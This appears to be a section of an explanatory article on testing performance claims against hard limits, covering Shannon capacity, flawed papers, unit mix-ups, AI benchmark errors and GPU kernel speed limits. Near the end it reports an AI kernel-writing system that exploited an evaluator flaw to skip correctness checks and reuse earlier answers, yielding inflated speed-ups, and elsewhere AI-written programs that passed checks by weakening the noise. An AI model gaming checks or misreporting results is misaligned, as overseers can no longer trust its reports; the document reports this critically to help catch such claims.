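Where the two ceilings are close together, the true capacity of the constellation lies below both. At 0 dB, Shannon's formula gives 1 bit per symbol, but four equally likely points (QPSK) can carry only 0.97 bits and two points (BPSK) only 0.72. BPSK carries less because it uses only one of the two real coordinates of each symbol.

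A constellation needs spare points to leave room for a code. Gottfried Ungerboeck calculated in the 1970s that doubling the constellation is enough, for example by sending 4 information bits per symbol with 32 points instead of 16. The V.34 telephone modem of the 1990s used up to 1,664 points, which can carry 10.7 bits per symbol. Its fastest version sent 33.6 kilobits per second at up to 3,429 symbols per second, or about 9.8 information bits per symbol. By Shannon's formula, this requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 29.5 dB, which a good telephone line could provide.

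The gain of a learned constellation over a square grid is also limited. If a link uses every point of a square grid equally often, its blocks of n symbols fill a cube in 2n dimensions. A ball of the same volume contains about as many grid points, but they lie closer to the centre on average and so take less power to send. This saving, called the shaping gain, grows with the number of dimensions and approaches a factor of πe/6 ≈ 1.42, or 1.53 dB.

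Getting most of the shaping gain is not especially hard. Costello and Forney put the shaping gain of a ball at about 0.75 dB in 8 dimensions and 1.1 dB in 24, and the V.34 modem achieved about 0.8 dB with a 16-dimensional scheme. A designer can also get shaping gain in two dimensions by crowding the points towards the centre or sending the inner ones more often.

A gain of 1.53 dB equals about half a bit per symbol. At 20 dB, a square grid with enough points can carry at least 6.15 bits per symbol, so a learned constellation can add at most 0.5 bits, or 8%. If a report gives a 15% gain at that SNR with ideal codes in both systems, the gain cannot come from shape alone. The baseline may have had too few points. A 64-point grid never carries more than 6 bits, so a 256-point grid could beat it at 20 dB without any learning. At 0 dB there is almost nothing to gain, because QPSK already achieves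 97% of the limit.

A design can show larger gains when it is compared with an uncoded link. At one symbol error in 100,000, an uncoded square grid needs about 8.5 dB more than Shannon's minimum. Coding can recover about 7 dB of that, and shaping can recover the remaining 1.53 dB. A constellation designed over several symbols at once is partly a code, so it can legitimately save more than 1.53 dB. Costello and Forney calculate that, before any shaping, the densest known grid saves 2.2 dB in 8 dimensions and 3.6 dB in 24 dimensions.

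Uncoded binary signals need an Eb/N0 of 9.6 dB for one bit error in 100,000, which is 11.2 dB above the floor of −1.59 dB. A code could save the full 11.2 dB only with unlimited bandwidth. At the original 2 bits per second per hertz, it can save at most 7.8 dB.

### The cost of short blocks

The packing argument relies on random shifts averaging out over a long block. In a short block they sometimes don't, and a code has to allow for unusually bad noise. Applications that cannot wait for a long block, such as the control of drones or factory machines, therefore have a lower practical ceiling. Hayashi and, in other work, Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú derived a formula for it, the normal approximation:

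R ≈ C − √(V ÷ n) × Q⁻¹(ε)

R and C are in bits per symbol here, n is the number of symbols in the block and ε is the share of blocks that may fail. The function Q⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, 3.09 for one block in 1,000. V measures how much the noise varies from block to block. For Gaussian noise, *Fluid Antenna System-Enabled UAV Communications in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (2025) gives it as

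V = (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + SNR)²) × (log₂ e)²

At 20 dB, V is 2.08. For blocks of 100 symbols and one failure in 1,000, the penalty is √(2.08 ÷ 100) × 3.09 = 0.45 bits per symbol, which lowers the ceiling from 6.66 to about 6.2 bits per symbol. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the block length, as *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) notes, so it falls to 0.045 bits per symbol for blocks of 10,000 symbols.

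This is an approximation, with an error of order (log n) ÷ n, which is a few hundredths of a bit for 100 symbols. A report of 6.25 bits per symbol under these conditions is therefore plausible, while 6.5 is hard to believe even though it is below Shannon's limit. The formula also assumes a steady channel. *On Noncoherent Multiple-Antenna Rayleigh Block-Fading Channels at Finite Blocklength* (2025) points out that many papers use the Gaussian version for wireless links, where it can miss the effects of how quickly the channel changes and how many independent paths the signal takes.

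### A claim based on longer signals

When a derivation gives a result above the Shannon limit, a reader can trace the energy, bandwidth, rate and reference limit through it and look for the equation where one of them changes. Several published papers show that this change can be small.

*Signal Constellations with Enhanced Energy Efficiency for High-Speed Communication Systems* (Bykhovskiy, 2026) proposes constellations that extend over many symbols and can supposedly work below Shannon's minimum SNR. Its main theorem is that errors become rarer as the signal gets longer, at any SNR and any spectral efficiency. That alone shows that something is wrong, because if the spectral efficiency stays fixed while the SNR falls towards zero, Eb/N0 falls below the Shannon limit of −1.59 dB.

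The mistake is in the energy. Bykhovskiy measures a signal's duration by n, the number of complex symbols it could hold, and the noise energy over that duration is n. For an SNR of ρ, the signal energy should therefore be nρ. The paper first scales the signal's coordinates so that their squares add up to n, which already accounts for the duration. It then multiplies the signal by √(nρ) when it should have multiplied by √ρ. The energy comes out as n²ρ, so the link has n times the power that its stated SNR implies. For the plotted signals with n = 50, that is 17 dB. (The error formula also assumes twice the noise power defined earlier in the paper, which gives back 3 dB.)

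Correcting this error reverses the theorem's conclusion. The spacing between neighbouring signal levels no longer depends on the signal's duration. The proposed receiver decides on each coordinate separately and fails if any decision is wrong, so it fails more often on longer signals, which have more coordinates.

The rate is also too high. Each signal is made up of groups of 2K different levels, and the order of the levels carries the data. There are (2K)! possible orders, so the spectral efficiency is log₂((2K)!) ÷ K. Bykhovskiy replaces this with log₂(4K²), citing Stirling's formula for factorials, but leaves out a term that approaches 2.9 bits as K grows. For K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the replacement gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are the efficiencies the paper plots. The exact values are 1, 2.3, 3.8 and 5.5.

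### Claims based on splitting a signal in two

*Orthogonal Cocktail BPSK* (Jiao, 2019) describes a four-point signal that supposedly carries more than QPSK and more than Shannon's formula allows. The four points lie at the ends of a cross. For each symbol, one stream of bits selects the horizontal or vertical bar, and a second stream selects which end of the bar to use. Each stream has its own error-correcting code. The receiver first decodes the first stream completely, which identifies the bar used for each symbol. Only two opposite points then remain possible, so the second stream is an ordinary BPSK signal with the full energy of the symbol.

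Jiao correctly assigns the second stream the capacity of BPSK, but assigns the first stream half the capacity of QPSK, which is too much. At 0 dB these are 0.72 and 0.49 bits, and their sum, 1.21 bits, exceeds the Shannon limit of 1 bit. Each bit in ordinary QPSK gets half the capacity because it has its own coordinate. On Jiao's cross, however, both neighbours of every point belong to the other bar, so noise is more likely to make the receiver mistake one bar for the other.

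The chain rule for information gives the first stream's correct share. The two streams together carry what the first carries alone plus what the second carries once the first is known. This total equals the capacity of QPSK at every SNR. At 0 dB, the four QPSK points carry 0.97 bits and the second stream carries 0.72 of them, which leaves 0.25 for the first. When the receiver decodes the first stream, the transmitter is also sending the second, which the receiver doesn't know yet. Jiao overlooks this in arguing that the first stream must be at least as easy to decode as QPSK because it is a QPSK transmission with half its data deleted.

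Jiao, Zheng and Yang (2019) simulated a system of this kind in a second paper, *A Signal Separation Method for Exceeding the Channel Capacity of BPSK Input*. The end-of-bar stream used a code of rate 1/2 and the bar stream one of rate 1/12, for a total of 0.58 bits per symbol. The system needed an Eb/N0 of 0.27 dB for one bit error in 100 million, 0.32 dB below the theoretical minimum for BPSK at that spectral efficiency.

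This result is possible. The transmitted signal has four points, so the capacity of a two-point signal doesn't limit it. Shannon's formula gives a minimum of −0.68 dB at 0.58 bits per second per hertz, and the simulated system needs nearly 1 dB more. The paper's energy and rate are right, but its reference limit is too low. The title is accurate because it mentions BPSK, but a reader who remembers only "exceeding the channel capacity" will get the wrong idea.

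The simulation also fits the chain rule. At the simulated SNR of about −2.1 dB, the chain rule allows the bar stream about 0.13 bits per symbol, and Jiao and colleagues sent 0.083. The reasoning in Jiao's first paper would give the bar stream 0.34.

### A claim of infinite capacity

*Towards Green and Infinite Capacity in Wireless Communication Networks* (Elmusrati, 2015) starts from the fact that a broadcaster needs no extra power when more people tune in. Suppose a base station has to send one bit to each of many phones. It could sort them into those due a 0 and those due a 1, then broadcast one symbol to each group. An array of transmit antennas keeps the groups separate by making its signals add up at the phones in one group and cancel at those in the other. Elmusrati concludes that the power needed to send two symbols is enough to serve any number of phones.

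The paper then replaces the phones with N antennas on a single receiver, and each antenna picks up one bit. The transmitter can now supposedly send any number of bits at once for the same power, so the data rate approaches infinity and the energy per bit approaches zero.

The paper's calculation includes the energy of a symbol only once, although N antennas each receive it. It assumes 1 joule per symbol at the receiver and a symbol energy 10 times N0. Each antenna needs 1 joule to detect its own bit, so N antennas collect N joules, and the transmitter must radiate at least that much. Each bit then has an Eb/N0 of 10 dB, regardless of N. This is well above the Shannon limit of −1.59 dB, so the link doesn't violate the limit, but its energy per bit doesn't fall as N increases.

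The comparison with broadcasting fails because a broadcast goes everywhere, and each listener picks up a tiny part of a wave that would otherwise be wasted. Elmusrati's array must instead produce a set signal strength at every antenna in one group and zero at every antenna in the other. With a given array, doing this generally takes more power as the group grows, and counting one symbol per group leaves out that increase. Adding antennas at both ends can raise the data rate without more power, and Ekin derives the multi-antenna capacity formula, which gives the limit for that case. Elmusrati asks in the conclusion whether the method violates Shannon's limit and leaves the question to further analysis.

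### Turbo codes, an unbelievable claim that was true

In *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, presented at a conference in Geneva in 1993, Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima described a code of rate 1/2 that needed an Eb/N0 of only 0.7 dB for one bit error in 100,000. According to Guizzo's *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (2004), the best earlier codes had needed about 3.5 dB more than Shannon's minimum. Many experts did not bother to read the paper. Costello and Forney recall a common reaction: "It can't be true; they must have made a 3 dB error".

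That suspicion was reasonable, because a factor of 2 is easy to leave out when defining noise power, and correcting such an error would have put the new code at 3.7 dB, about where the older codes were. Berrou had the same worry and told Guizzo that he looked for errors in the program every day. The inventors were also outsiders from electronics, and MIT News reports that they developed the codes largely by trial and error, with no elegant theory of why they worked so well.

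The table, however, gives no reason to reject the claim. A code of rate 1/2 on a four-point constellation delivers 1 bit per second per hertz, for which the minimum Eb/N0 is 0 dB. The paper compared its result with that figure, and the code needed 0.7 dB, which is above the minimum. If the inventors had reported −2.3 dB, a 3 dB improvement, the claim could have been rejected without a test because it would have been below the limit.

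The main obstacle to using long codes is that comparing the received signal with every possible message takes an astronomical amount of computing. The method avoids this comparison. The transmitter sends the data along with check bits from two simple encoders, one of which reads the data in a scrambled order. The receiver has a simple decoder for each set of check bits. The first decoder estimates how likely each data bit is to be a 1 and passes only the new information to the second, which uses it to improve its own estimates and passes its new information back. In the simulation by Berrou and colleagues, each block contained 65,536 data bits and the exchange ran for 18 rounds. They simulated 128 blocks, about 8 million bits, so an error rate of one in 100,000 means about 80 wrong bits.

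Other laboratories soon got the same results. In *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications*, Divsalar and Pollara (1995) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory confirmed the original paper's accuracy. They noted that it left out details others needed to reproduce the work, and they published a complete encoder and decoder. By 2004, turbo codes were in Japanese mobile phones and a European space probe.

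Later codes have come so close to the limit that new ones can get little closer. In 2001 Chung, Forney and colleagues published a code of another type, with blocks of 10 million bits, that came within 0.04 dB of the limit for binary signals in simulation. An AI system could still find a code that is shorter or easier to decode. But if it reports a new long code of the same rate that works at a signal-to-noise ratio even 0.1 dB lower, with binary signals, Gaussian noise and an equally low error rate, the report is wrong, because such a code would beat the limit.

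## Which mix-ups of units and metrics create false gains?

False gains often come from comparing two numbers that measure different things. Each mix-up produces an error of a typical size, so the size of a false gain, such as 3 dB or a factor of eight, can help identify the mix-up.

| Mix-up | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| Noise in one real coordinate used for a whole complex symbol | factor of 2 (3.0 dB), or up to 1 bit/s/Hz |
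| One-sided bandwidth used for two-sided | factor of 2 |
| 20 log used for 10 log | the decibel figure doubles |
| Eb/N0 read as SNR | 3.0 dB at 2 information bits per symbol, 6.0 dB at 4, 7.8 dB at 6 |
| dBm read as dBW | factor of 1,000 (30 dB) |
| Bits read as bytes | factor of 8 |
| Bits per symbol reported as bits/s/Hz | 1 + roll-off, typically 1.05 to 1.35 |
| Raw rate reported as goodput | 1.43 at a code rate of 0.7, more with pilots and lost blocks |
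| Bit error rate compared with block error rate | anything from 1 to the number of bits in a block |
| Percentage of a decibel figure | no fixed size |

### Errors of a factor of two

A complex symbol has two real coordinates, and the noise power splits equally between them. Toksöz (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 Edge Models for MATLAB Signal-Processing Code*, tested whether small language models get this right. In one task, a program had to generate a tone of amplitude 2 and add noise at an SNR of 15 dB. The tone's power is 2² = 4 and 15 dB is a ratio of 31.6, so the total noise power should be 4 ÷ 31.6 = 0.126, or 0.063 in each coordinate.

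If a simulator uses 0.063 for the whole symbol, the true SNR is 18 dB, and every receiver looks 3 dB better than it is. Using 0.126 for each coordinate makes every receiver look 3 dB worse. A 3 dB error changes Shannon's limit by almost 1 bit per second per hertz at high SNR (from 6.66 to 7.65 at 20 dB), but by only 0.58 at 0 dB (from 1 to 1.58).

Some papers count real coordinates. *Random Spherical Codes at High SNR* (2026), for example, gives its SNR "per real channel use", meaning for each real number sent. If a signal's power is split equally between the two coordinates of a complex symbol, this SNR equals the SNR per complex symbol, because signal and noise both halve. But the rate limit at 20 dB is 3.33 bits per real number and 6.66 per complex symbol, so a reviewer who mixes the two could reject a good design.

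Bandwidth can also be off by a factor of 2. One problem in *EMRB* has a QPSK signal with 500,000 symbols per second and a roll-off of 0.35. The signal occupies 675 kHz and carries 1 megabit per second, or 1.48 bits per second per hertz. When a receiver shifts it down to zero frequency, its spectrum runs from −337.5 to +337.5 kHz. Someone who counts only the positive frequencies gets 2.96 bits per second per hertz, which is impossible for an ordinary QPSK link.

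Using the wrong decibel formula causes a similar error. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so engineers use 10 log₁₀ for a power ratio and 20 log₁₀ for an amplitude ratio. A design that doubles the received power gains 3 dB, but the amplitude formula gives 6 dB. This mistake doubles any gain in decibels, so a true gain of 10 dB becomes 20 dB.

### Which signal-to-noise ratio?

A link that delivers 4 information bits per symbol at an SNR of 16 dB has an Eb/N0 of 10 dB, because each bit gets a quarter of the symbol's energy. If an AI system lists that 10 dB in a table of other designs' SNRs, its own design appears to need 6 dB less SNR than it does. The link also appears to break the Shannon limit, which requires an SNR of at least 11.8 dB for 4 bits per second per hertz. Using the energy per transmitted bit instead of the energy per information bit causes a smaller error, 3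 dB at a code rate of 1/2.

The conversion between SNR and Eb/N0 also depends on the bandwidth over which the noise is measured. The QPSK signal in *EMRB* has an SNR of 33.4 dB and an Eb/N0 of 31.7 dB, a difference of 1.7 dB. The SNR covers the full 675 kHz, including the sloping edges of the spectrum, so the right divisor is the spectral efficiency of 1.48. Dividing by QPSK's 2 bits per symbol would wrongly give a difference of 3.0 dB.

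The recording is 20 MHz wide, and the problem gives the noise for that whole width. Only a small part of this noise falls in the signal's band. Forgetting to scale the noise down makes the calculated SNR 14.7 dB too low, at 18.7 dB.

The reverse mistake can look like a huge improvement. In another of Toksöz's tasks, a program receives 16,384 samples of a tone 10 dB weaker than the noise. A Fourier transform sorts the samples into 16,384 narrow frequency bands. The tone ends up in one band while the noise spreads over all of them, so the SNR in the tone's band is 32 dB. Both figures are correct, but comparing them gives a gain of 42 dB, which any receiver gets from the same transform.

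A program can also set the noise level from the wrong signal power. One of Toksöz's tasks was to measure the delay of a noisy radar pulse that fills 70 of 256 samples. Some programs averaged the pulse's power over all 256 samples, including the zeros, which made the noise 5.6 dB too weak and the task easier. The automatic checker missed this until Toksöz found the fault in a program that had passed and added a test of the noise level.

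### Prefixes, bytes and decibel units

Larger errors are usually easier to notice. The simulated base station in *WirelessBench* transmits at 46 dBm, or about 40 watts. Misreading this as 46 dBW gives about 40 kilowatts, and at high SNR the extra 30 dB raises the Shannon limit by about 10 bits per second per hertz.

The 64-point link with a roll-off of 0.25 carries 67.2 megabits per second, or 8.4 megabytes per second, in a 20 MHz channel. If someone writes the rate as 67.2 MB/s, with a capital B, the link would appear to have a spectral efficiency of 26.9 bits per second per hertz, which requires an SNR of at least 81 dB.

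Mistakes in unit prefixes cause the largest errors. One of Toksöz's radar chirps, which are tones whose frequency rises steadily, rises by 1.808 MHz per microsecond. That equals 1.808 × 10¹² hertz per second, but some programs used 1.808 × 10⁶, which is a million times too small. Such programs still run and print a plausible number.

Another common mistake is to confuse decibels with plain ratios. In one *WirelessBench* problem, a 50 MHz channel with an SNR of 0.1 has a capacity of 6.87 megabits per second. Reading the 0.1 as decibels gives 50.8, about seven times the correct value. At high SNR, putting decibels straight into a formula that needs a ratio makes the limit too low. Using 20 instead of 100 for an SNR of 20 dB lowers it from 6.66 to 4.39 bits per second per hertz, which would make some legitimate links look impossible.

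### Rates and error rates

Reporting bits per symbol as bits per second per hertz leaves out the roll-off, so with a roll-off of 0.25 it overstates the spectral efficiency by 25%.

A constellation's name is an even weaker guide to a link's spectral efficiency. In the 5G table that *WirelessBench* uses, links with 64-point constellations range from 2.73 to 5.55 bits per second per hertz because the code rate varies from 0.46 to 0.93. These values are bits per symbol times code rate, so they leave out pilots and guard intervals. In one example, the benchmark multiplies 1.91 bits per second per hertz by a 6.92 MHz bandwidth to get 13.2 megabits per second. The pilots and cyclic prefix of the pilot-based link described earlier would reduce that to about 10.6.

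Reporting the raw rate as goodput causes a larger error. For the pilotless link, the raw rate of 6 bits per symbol is 43% above the ceiling of 4.2. If the pilot-based link loses 10% of its blocks, it delivers 3.24 bits per symbol, and the raw rate is 85% too high.

A block fails if even one of its bits is wrong, so the block error rate is never lower than the bit error rate, and it can be higher by a factor of up to the number of bits in the block. In the equalizer tests by Aït Aoudia and colleagues, each block carried 8,192 information bits. At that size, a bit error rate of one in 10,000 could mean a block error rate anywhere from 0.01%, if the errors are concentrated in a few blocks, to 82%, if they are spread over many. Comparing one design's bit error rate with another's block error rate can therefore create a false advantage of up to a factor of thousands.

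A large cut in errors can produce only a small gain in data delivered. The AI-designed equalizer lost about 45% fewer blocks than the reference, averaged over the two test conditions. If a link's block error rate falls by 45%, from 10% to 5.5%, its goodput rises by only 5%.

Percentages of decibel figures are meaningless because decibels are logarithms. Lowering a transmitter's power from 30 dBm to 27 dBm halves it, but a careless writer might report a 10% reduction. In dBW the same change is from 0 to −3, and the percentage change is undefined because the starting value is zero. The error can also exaggerate an improvement. Reducing a code's gap to Shannon's minimum from 0.5 dB to 0.25 dB halves the gap in decibels but saves only 5.6% of the power.

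### How often AI systems make these mistakes

*WirelessBench*, published in March 2026, was built to catch such errors. It has 3,392 problems in three tiers. The first tier has 1,392 textbook questions. The second has 1,000 problems in which a model has to look up a user's signal quality with a software tool and then allocate bandwidth to that user. The third has another 1,000 in which the user is moving and the model also has to predict their next position.

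Numerical answers get full marks within 1% of the correct value, 0.9 within 5%, 0.7 within 10% and zero beyond that. An answer with the wrong unit or order of magnitude scores zero however close its digits are, so an answer of 6.87 kilobits per second to the capacity problem above gets no credit.

GPT-4o scored 68% without tools. Of its errors, 31% came from a wrong formula, 28% from a break in the chain of reasoning (such as using a bandwidth as a data rate), 23% from units or magnitudes and 18% from arithmetic. Confusing decibels with plain ratios counted as a formula error, so the share of unit mistakes was probably higher than 23%. The agents that made almost no unit errors had tools such as a unit converter and a Python interpreter.

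GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones do better. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a study of how models react to errors planted in their reasoning, reports that models often rechecked mathematical errors but let unit errors pass. GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong conversion and carried it through to its final answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

The best evidence on current models comes from *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with 2026 models. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. In their 411 verdicts, they attributed the mistake to a calculation slip 261 times and to a unit only once. The 11 models in the main test scored between 90% and 100% on digital communications.

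These results probably understate unit errors somewhat. The automatic check accepts answers that are off by certain unit factors, such as metres for millimetres, so some slips would have counted as correct and never reached the experts. The experts also recorded only the most fundamental error in each answer, so they left out a unit error if the formula was also wrong. Still, unit errors now seem rare on exam-style problems.

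Unit errors are more common when small models write code. Toksöz tested two models that run on a laptop, and the smaller one made unit errors in 15 of 66 programs. Training on 66 worked examples cut this to 9 or 7, depending on the training method. The larger model went from 4 to none. Training was less effective against mistakes in the noise, such as the missing factor of 2, which fell from 11 programs to 7 for the smaller model and from 7 to 6 for the larger. Toksöz attributes the difference to conventions being easy to copy from an example, whereas building a signal correctly takes more than copying.

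### How the baseline changes the headline

A headline can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The speed-ups of 3.6 and 66 given earlier for the AI-designed equalizer are two of eight truthful ones, because Aït Aoudia and colleagues timed it against four conventional equalizers on two machines. It takes 2.17 milliseconds per frame on the workstation GPU and 3.52 on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer:

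| Baseline | Time on workstation GPU | Speed-up | Time on DGX Spark | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary approximate message passing | 7.76 ms | 3.6 | 12.16 ms | 3.5 |
| Expectation propagation | 18.64 ms | 8.6 | 108.00 ms | 30.7 |
| Message passing | 58.56 ms | 27 | 365.92 ms | 104 |
| Linear filter (LMMSE) | 143.84 ms | 66 | 741.92 ms | 211 |

The figure to quote is 3.6 because it compares the new equalizer with its strongest competitor. Aït Aoudia and colleagues also tuned the conventional methods and optimised their code, which makes the comparison fairer.

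The 66-fold speed-up mostly reflects how slow that version of the linear filter is, because it solves a single system of 4,096 equations. The AI-designed equalizer uses a regularity in the channel to split this into 64 systems of 64 equations, which takes far less computing. A linear filter can use the same method, and the most accurate one from the AI system's search took only 2.24 milliseconds. Compared with that filter, the AI-designed equalizer's main advantage is accuracy, with an error score of 0.549 versus 0.659.

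Reports can also combine the best figures of different designs. The most accurate equalizers in the search had an error score of 0.496, but the faster of them took 5.28 milliseconds. If a summary pairs 0.496 with another design's time of 2.17 milliseconds, it reports a combination that no design in the search achieved.

The same speedup can also be reported as different percentages. An equalizer that is 3.6 times as fast as its competitor can be described as taking 72% less time or as being 258% faster. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (2026) recommends stating which resources were equal for all methods and comparing against strong algorithms designed by experts.

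### Working through a muddled claim

The first step in checking a claim is to write it as a quantity with a unit and state the conditions and baseline. The next is to convert everything to base units such as hertz, seconds, watts, bits and plain ratios, and check that the dimensions agree. The last is to try extreme cases where the right answer is obvious.

Checking dimensions can rule out many wrong formulas. *WirelessMathBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical multiple-choice question that lists several equations for a channel, only one of which has the right dimensions and fits the physical constraints. But this check misses many of the errors above. It can't distinguish bits per symbol from bits per second per hertz, because one hertz is one cycle per second and the seconds cancel. It also misses an error of a factor of 2, which has no dimensions. Checking the formula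 in extreme cases can catch both errors.

Suppose an AI system reports that its new link "reaches 6.4 bits/s/Hz at 8 dB, 20% lower than before". The design file specifies 16 signal points, a code rate of 0.75, pilots in one symbol out of ten, a roll-off of 0.25 and 8 million symbols per second. An ordinary link with 16 points can't exceed 4 bits/s/Hz, so something is wrong with the 6.4 figure.

The file's 8 million symbols per second carry 4 bits each, or 32 megabits per second. At the reported 6.4 bits per second per hertz, the bandwidth would be 5 MHz, but with a roll-off of 0.25 the signal occupies 8 × 1.25 = 10 MHz. The system counted only the positive frequencies, which halved the bandwidth and doubled the reported efficiency. The correct value is 3.2 bits per second per hertz.

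Setting M = 2 confirms the error, because the system's formula then gives 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 bits per second per hertz, although two signal points can carry at most 1. The formula also counts the bits sent rather than the information received. It doesn't contain the SNR, so it gives the same rate even when the SNR is near zero and the receiver picks up almost nothing but noise. Including the code rate and the pilots leaves 32 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 21.6 megabits per second, or 2.16 bits per second per hertz, before any losses.

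The system's program calculates the 8 dB from the energy per information bit, so this figure is an Eb/N0. The corresponding SNR is 8 + 10 log₁₀ 2.16 = 11.3 dB. At that SNR, Shannon's limit is 3.87 bits per second per hertz, well above the corrected rate of 2.16.

The baseline link needed 10 dB, and going from 10 dB to 8 dB would save 37% of the energy per bit, not 20%. But the old figure is for one failed block in 1,000, and the new one is for one wrong bit in 1,000. If each block carries 1,000 information bits, the new link could be losing anywhere from 0.1% of its blocks to all of them. Nobody can tell whether the new link saves any energy until both are measured at the same block error rate.

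## How do hardware limits expose impossible speed-ups in AI-written code?

A program's running time also has a theoretical limit, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find it for a GPU program, called a kernel. A kernel carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on thousands of arithmetic units at once. Neural networks run the same few kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel saves a lot of electricity and money.

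Most developers use the kernels that come with PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. AI systems now write replacements, often in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and their reported speed-ups are measured against PyTorch's own kernels. Some of the gains are real. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how kernels written by coding agents, with no human edits, won first place in one category of a contest with 245 submissions. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, another AI system, has a reported average speed-up of 1.56x on 100 basic tasks. Other systems have reported speed-ups of more than 100x, and a hardware limit can show which of those are impossible.

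### The speed-of-light time

A kernel has to do arithmetic and to move data between the GPU's main memory and the chip. Each takes a minimum time:

arithmetic time = operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

A GPU can process one batch of data while it fetches the next, so in the best case computing and fetching overlap completely and the kernel takes only as long as the slower of the two. Engineers call this minimum the speed-of-light time.

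KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks, is the usual test for AI systems that write kernels. Its maintainers recommend comparing results with the speed-of-light time, the shortest time the hardware allows. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations. The numbers are in BF16, a 2-byte format in which the H100 can do up to 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least about 0.138 milliseconds.

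The two inputs and the result each take up 2 × 4,096² ≈ 33.6 million bytes. Moving all three at 3.35 trillion bytes per second takes 0.030 milliseconds. The guideline's figure is 0.029 because it counts 96 binary megabytes as 96 million bytes. The arithmetic takes longer, so the minimum time is 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time reported by an AI system indicates an error.

The ratio of operations to bytes, called the arithmetic intensity, determines which of the two times is larger. The H100 can do 990 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 296 BF16 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The matrix product needs about 1,365 operations per byte, so arithmetic sets its limit. Adding the two matrices would move the same 101 million bytes but need only one operation per entry, so memory would set the limit, at 0.030 milliseconds. Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of the highest possible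 arithmetic rate against intensity climbs until it reaches the chip's peak and then runs flat.

The 0.138-millisecond limit is for a kernel that keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time, reads each input only once and takes no time to start. Good kernels are usually slower, so the maintainers advise looking more closely even at one that only just reaches the limit. The limit is also based on the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, and some algorithms need fewer operations.

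Start-up time matters most for small tasks. In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of tasks finished so quickly that launching the kernel could take up much of the measured time. One of them, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. The maintainers enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, so a speed-up now reflects the kernel's own work.

### The largest possible speed-up

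Dividing the baseline's time by the minimum time gives a ceiling on any speed-up:

largest possible speed-up = baseline time ÷ speed-of-light time

If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for the matrix product above, no kernel can be more than 0.2 ÷ 0.138 ≈ 1.45 times as fast. A 100-fold speed-up is possible only if the baseline takes at least 100 times the hardware's minimum time.

Such wasteful baselines exist. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The PyTorch reference code writes out the diagonal matrix with all its zeros and does a full matrix product, although multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number would be enough. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, lists an AI-written kernel for this task that takes 0.05 milliseconds and is 54.4 times as fast as PyTorch, so PyTorch must have taken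 about 2.7 milliseconds.

The matrices use FP32, which takes 4 bytes per number. Reading one matrix and writing another moves 134 million bytes, which takes at least 0.040 milliseconds on an H100. The reference code takes 2.7 milliseconds, so the largest possible speed-up is about 2.7 ÷ 0.040 ≈ 67. The claimed speed-up of 54.4 is within that limit, but it is due more to the slowness of the reference code than to the quality of the new kernel.

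Even a speed-up of 100 times or more can be genuine if the baseline is slow enough. In *Auto-research with codex*, the blogger sankalp reports using an AI agent to write a kernel 232 times as fast as the baseline in a matrix-factoring contest.

### Sakana AI's retracted speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to find faster GPU kernels and timed the candidates on an H100. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for instance normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, but the median over all 250 KernelBench tasks was 1.34 times.

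Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. One Twitter user examined some of them, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, relays the explanation that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel skip the correctness check. Sakana AI admitted this within days and apologised, according to Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company had already discarded some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times, which fits the original median. A few false results barely change a median, but the headline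 figures were the most extreme of 250 results.

The 381-fold speed-up for instance normalisation should have looked suspicious. Instance normalisation rescales each channel of an image to a standard mean and spread. It takes few operations per number, so memory bandwidth limits its speed, and a kernel has to read the data and write the result at least once. A 381-fold speed-up is therefore possible only if PyTorch's version takes at least 381 times as long as one read and one write of the data.

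### Checking the 147-fold claim

A lower triangular matrix has only zeros above its diagonal. PyTorch's ordinary matrix product multiplies those zeros like any other numbers, so a kernel that skips them has a real advantage. When two lower triangular matrices are multiplied, the entry in row i and column j of the result needs only i − j + 1 multiplications on or below the diagonal, and none above it. For n × n matrices, this adds up to about n³/6 multiplications instead of n³, a roughly sixfold reduction.

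If PyTorch ran at the GPU's peak rate, the largest possible speed-up would be 6x. If PyTorch ran at half that rate, the limit would be 12x. A 147x speed-up is possible only if PyTorch runs at no more than 6 ÷ 147 ≈ 4% of the peak rate.

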